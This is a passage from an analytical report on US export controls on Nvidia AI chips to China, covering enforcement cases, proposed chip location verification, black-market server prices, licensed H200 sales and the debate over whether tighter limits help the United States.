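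The claim about 50 or 60 cases is harder to judge. In their joint statement, the two departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the US Department of Justice. Those charges are evidence of enforcement, but they don't show what happened to the cases that never reached a prosecutor. Some may have ended because a lead was wrong or because BIS had no one to work on it. Kessler had told Congress in July that his staff had too many leads. An official who wanted to drop a case could give the same explanation. BIS's case files would help settle this, particularly if they record who closed each investigation and why.

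President Trump defended Lutnick in mid-November but also said, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The remark leaves unclear what Lutnick might have delayed, or why. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts affected the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

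### Checking a chip's location

Some lawmakers want chips to provide evidence of their location. In one method, a trusted server in, for example, Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. Even a radio signal travelling at the full speed of light could reach only 1,500 kilometres and return within 10 milliseconds.

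Bends in cables and router delays may make a chip in Johor seem further away than it is, causing it to fail the test. A chip in Shenzhen can't seem closer than it is, because it can't make the signal travel faster. A smuggler could set up a computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer on the chip's behalf, but that computer would need the chip's secret key, so the system's security depends on how hard the key is to extract.

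The time limit also has to suit the location. Bangkok is about 830 kilometres from the nearest part of Yunnan, in southern China, so a chip just over the Chinese border could in theory respond to a server in Bangkok within 10 milliseconds. Thailand would therefore need a limit of about 8 milliseconds. In northern Vietnam, which borders China, the method might not be precise enough to be useful.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The server then gets no response, but this doesn't prove diversion, since honest operators also run closed networks and have machines under repair. If 500 of a company's chips stop responding in the same week, though, BIS has a good idea of where to send one of its few officers. Helping BIS decide where to inspect may be the main benefit of location checks. They can't show who owns a data centre in Johor or who rents it from Shanghai, because the chips would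 be where they should be.

In his letter, Cotton asked the Commerce Department to consider working with willing companies to put anti-diversion software on chips going to Malaysia. He suggested clearing those shipments through customs faster, which would give honest buyers a reason to accept the checks. He also cited the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for using "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips.

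The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary up to a year after the act became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

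Under the bill, Commerce could choose facility inspections or company attestations instead of timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Attestations would add very little, since false statements about where servers were going were central to most of the court cases. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and that a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. She would prefer random visits or very short notice.

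The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because a method can work in Nvidia's laboratory and still be untested on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to hide them.

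The act was not yet law as of 8 December 2026. The House had included it in its annual defence bill, with two other measures restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the committee's one-year deadline survives, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. It would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover servers that are already in a foreign data centre and stay with the same owner.

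## Whether pressure on suppliers has reduced diversion

Restricted Nvidia servers became far more expensive in China during 2026, and dealers there attribute the increase to the crackdown on smuggling. This is the best sign so far that American pressure has had an effect. But growing demand could also have raised prices, and American prosecutors, investigators in Taiwan and Malaysia, and the Chinese government all made the servers harder to buy at about the same time as Nvidia's checks did.

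The answer also depends on the aim of the pressure. Officials might want to reduce the number of diverted chips, make restricted buyers pay more or wait longer, or mainly limit how much computing power those buyers end up with. Progress on one of these aims doesn't guarantee progress on the others. If Chinese demand doubles, smugglers may deliver more chips than before at a higher price. If Nvidia had exposed a Chinese front company in Malaysia in 2025, the owner could have legally rented similar chips from a nearby data centre and lost no computing power. If Washington licensed enough direct sales to China, smuggling might nearly disappear while Chinese companies had more chips than ever.

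### Black-market prices

Two years earlier, restricted chips were not especially scarce in China. Data centres there charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, less than American data centres did, according to Financial Times reporting cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In July 2025, the Financial Times found that Nvidia's much newer B200 was the most "widely available" chip on the Chinese black market, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. By then, server makers had inspected customers in Southeast Asia and BIS had published its red flags for AI chips. Those measures may have stopped some sales, but too few to make the chips hard to find.

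News reports give a rough price history for the B300, a newer server with eight chips. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, give prices for late 2025 and April 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026), a Tom's Hardware article, gives June prices from the Financial Times. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price for early November. The last price comes from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese account of a South China Morning Post report.

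| Date | Price in China | Price in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | $500,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | $550,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million) | Nearly $400,000 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Not reported |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | Not reported |

Chinese buyers paid about 17 per cent more than American buyers in late 2025 and about 86 per cent more by April. The American price rose by $50,000 and the Chinese price by about $440,000, so a worldwide shortage of chips or memory can explain only a small part of the increase in China.

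The later prices are less reliable. Downing's headline price of $2.8 million is for a "rack", which could mean a bigger system than one server. The $3 million price is for a server, but resellers in Shenzhen said they had no B300s in stock, so it may not reflect actual sales. The doubling between late 2025 and June is much better supported, because two news organisations found it separately.

Chinese demand was growing quickly too. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note in which several Chinese AI developers reported that their models were used up to six or seven times as much in February and March 2026 as in December. A company with that much growth in use would pay more for a server even if smuggling had not fallen.

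Traders' accounts of supply help to separate the two explanations. They told the Financial Times that supplies had dwindled since American investigators stepped up their work at the end of 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. One said it was "becoming increasingly risky for intermediaries to deal in these chips". If demand were the only cause, dealers should have been selling more servers. Traders have a reason to exaggerate scarcity, but sources told Reuters much the same thing in April.

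They connected the sharpest rise to the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder. Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers later, so the cut can't explain the doubling of prices by June. It may have contributed to the increase after June, but the evidence for those months is the weakest. The prices suggest that requests and guidance achieved little by themselves in 2024 and 2025, and that the market changed when authorities started arresting people.

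High prices also reward smugglers who are still in business. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who bought servers at the American price and lost the whole amount on each one seized had to deliver about 85 per cent of them to break even at late-2025 prices. In April, 54 per cent was enough. If buyers really pay $3 million for a server that still costs $550,000 in the United States, the smuggler could lose four out of five and still make money. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which matters much less to a broker in Shenzhen than to one in California.

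### Beijing's part in the shortage

The Chinese government has also been keeping Nvidia chips out. Fortune (2025) reported that China banned purchases of Nvidia's products that September. After the Trump administration approved exports of the H200, a less advanced chip than the B300, Beijing told customs officers to block it, according to Tom's Hardware.

China's restrictions on H200 imports probably pushed up black-market prices. Companies that had expected to buy H200s lawfully and couldn't had more reason to buy smuggled B300s, and Pan and colleagues list uncertainty about the H200 among the causes of the price rise. Chinese customs officers looking for H200s may also have found smuggled servers, though nobody appears to have reported how many. Beijing therefore caused some of the shortage that looks like a success for American enforcement.

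New Chinese chips should have held down Nvidia's prices in China, since buyers who can get a good domestic chip have less need for smuggled ones. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported in June that output was limited and that its software trailed Nvidia's. If Huawei had made more of the chips, Nvidia's prices in China might have risen less.

Even servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020, rose in price from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. Buyers seem to have been taking whatever they could find, which is consistent with either a fall in smuggling or a surge in demand.

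### What Chinese companies say they are missing

Martin Lau, the president of WeChat owner Tencent, called the November rule's restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next AI model would take longer to train, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Tencent expects less of an effect on inference, according to DIGITIMES's *騰訊：美國晶片限制影響模型訓練* (2026). One would expect this difference, since the rule lets small installations go on serving Chinese customers without a licence.

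Alibaba's AI cloud business grew by 53 per cent in the latest quarter, and its chief executive told investors that growth might slow to between 30 and 45 per cent until the company's own chips were ready (Sean, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*).

Executives have reasons to exaggerate chip shortages. They can blame a shortage for slower growth, and complaining about American rules may win sympathy in Beijing. However, a listed company that tells investors it will grow more slowly usually expects its share price to fall, so the warnings are some evidence that the shortages are real.

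Lau's remarks are mostly evidence about renting, which was generally lawful until 19 November. They therefore show that a licence rule can slow a Chinese developer down, but provide very little evidence about whether Nvidia's customer checks had stopped smugglers.

Rental rates also suggest that AI chips have become scarcer in China. A Financial Times survey in June found that Chinese rates, which were lower than American ones in 2024, had matched or passed them, according to Tom's Hardware. After the November rule, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent. In the United States, where a worldwide shortage would also have raised rents, the rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, according to 方.

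The rule may also have caused some of the American fall. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that data centres in Asia have been trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. If so, computing power moved from Chinese users to American ones within weeks, which is what Washington wanted. It is too early to know how long that will last.

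### Whether smugglers found other routes

If smugglers move from Malaysia to another country, arrests in Malaysia may fall while just as many chips reach China. Traders told the Financial Times that stricter controls in Taiwan and Malaysia had restricted their usual routes. They did not say where the trade had gone, and no public source appears to have tracked smugglers moving between countries in 2026.

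Smugglers apparently kept using Malaysia after the crackdown began, since the airport seizure of October 2026 came months after traders had described the route as drying up. Trade records also show shipments through India and Vietnam from 2023 to 2025, so smugglers already had other routes, but the records are too old to show whether they have switched to them.

Court cases come too late to help much in judging whether pressure on suppliers has reduced diversion. In May, Fortune (2026) described a growing list of smuggling cases, but more charges could mean either more smuggling or just that investigators are catching up.

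The November rule has created another possible source of chips. Stan reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since it took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule had directly caused the surge.

Most of these chips may go to lawful buyers. Nvidia can check a customer before selling to it, but has much less control over a broker who resells the chips. Two companies in Japan can generally trade them without a licence if neither has a Chinese parent and they aren't supplying a large Chinese customer. Chips that are hard to sell in one part of Asia are worth several times as much in another, so some buyers on the resale market will be smugglers.

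Chips may also be resold from China to other countries. According to Stan, a vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians too, though one vendor's claim isn't enough to establish how common this is.

### Licensed sales to China

While the US government was pressing suppliers to keep chips away from Chinese buyers, it was also approving large sales to them. On 19 November 2026, the day the new rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868.

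The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000, and Baidu, BYD, DiDi and Kuaishou could buy similar or smaller amounts. These seven companies account for 572,000 chips, so other buyers must have received approval for about 308,000.

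BIS's tables, dated 11 May, mark the sales reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) as "Approved, not shipped", so the article is not evidence that China received the chips. David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Pan and colleagues report that none had shipped by 30 April because the US and Chinese governments disagreed about the conditions. In June, Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities still had not let companies buy the approved chips.

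Deliveries after that are less certain. EconoTimes, citing a Reuters report, writes that Nvidia said it had "stopped shipping" H200s to China despite having some licences. The phrase could mean that a few went out over the summer or only that Nvidia had given up trying to ship them, and nobody has published a delivery figure.

If China had received all 879,868 approved H200s, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. An H200 performs about as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the approved chips come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents.

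When he announced the January policy, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". Applicants have to meet the policy's testing and screening conditions and show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers. According to 方, President Trump has suggested doing something similar with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, in two or three years, once newer hardware is out.

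On this view, licensing an H200 for Tencent is consistent with prosecuting someone who smuggles a B300, because BIS has more control over the licensed sale and withholds the best chips. A legal supply of H200s might also reduce smuggling, since a company that can get them has less reason to pay a million dollars for a server without a warranty.

The policy is harder to defend if the purpose is to limit China's computing power. A distributor that turns away a doubtful company in Johor to keep 80 chips out of Chinese hands may reasonably ask why BIS approved 75,000 for Alibaba. Then in November, BIS blacklisted a company described as an Alibaba subsidiary, citing the risk of diversion. The distributor's legal duties are unchanged, but people work less hard to follow rules whose purpose they doubt. Because Beijing blocked the sales, the approvals have so far probably done more to weaken the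 government's message to suppliers than its control of chips.

The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to China. If BIS had approved these intermediaries, the licence system could itself have become a route for diversion. But the committee called the companies only "possible" fronts, and its announcement doesn't name them or say whether BIS approved the requests.

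### Who pays for the pressure

Nvidia has lost surprisingly few sales. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply, according to Stan.

Smaller cloud companies can't replace customers so easily. Udinmwen reported one reaction to Nvidia's demand that foreign cloud providers earn most of their revenue outside China: "It will definitely hurt business." An operator that has already bought its chips still owes its lenders money when a Chinese customer leaves. At the American rate of $7.19 an hour for each chip, it would lose about $170,000 a day in rent on 1,000 idle B300s.

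Those providers were mostly doing lawful business, and the same may be true of many Asian buyers that Nvidia dropped or that now have to wait for a licence. Their losses would be easier to justify if BIS could say how many chips the checks had kept from being diverted. BIS has published no such number, and the price evidence isn't enough to calculate one.

### Whether tighter limits help or harm the United States

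Supporters of tighter limits can point to how much Chinese companies will pay. A buyer who spends twice the American price on a server that Nvidia won't repair evidently has no good substitute. Chinese chipmakers were reportedly sold out in the summer of 2026, so a company that couldn't get an Nvidia chip couldn't just order a Huawei one. If AI is improving quickly, even a year's delay in training a model may matter a lot.

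They also have a good answer to the claim that American limits drove China to make its own chips, which is that Beijing blocked H200s that Washington was willing to sell. A government that turns down American chips to protect its own industry will presumably keep supporting that industry whatever BIS does.

Their opponents argue that each lost sale gives Chinese chipmakers money and customers. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips because of the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent may move as much as half of its budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). Large customers' engineers also find faults in the new chips and write software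 for them, and after a few years of that work the customers may not want to switch back.

Nvidia had 55 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in April, according to Pan and colleagues, so it has an obvious interest in this argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that China can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them because it has enough green energy, according to Semafor. That works only if Chinese factories can produce the extra chips. Brookings, which doesn't sell chips, reaches a related conclusion, that the United States has already lost its dominance of the Chinese market and shouldn't endanger its lead elsewhere by trying to hold China back.

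Lau's forecast partly supports both sides. He said the American embargo would slow AI down but China's domestic suppliers would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). The two sides then disagree about how long the slowdown will last and how much the embargo will help those suppliers catch up faster.

Little of this is an argument for tolerating smuggling. Nvidia wants to sell to China under licence, and it told Reuters that diverting its systems was "a recipe for failure". It is consistent to want both more licensed sales and more arrests. But stopping smugglers sends some of their customers to Huawei, so anyone who thinks lost Nvidia sales strengthen Huawei has to count that as a drawback of effective enforcement too.

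It would be most useful to know what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei lacks factory capacity or memory, another billion dollars of orders will do little for it in 2027, and tighter export limits will leave Chinese developers short of chips. If it mainly lacks customers and mature software, the same orders could help it a lot. Huawei's output over the next year and how quickly Tencent can train a competitive model on domestic chips would help settle this. It would also help to know whether Chinese companies would still buy H200s if Beijing let them. If they would, American suppliers could still gain from licensed sales, but if they wouldn't, relaxing the limits won't win the market back.
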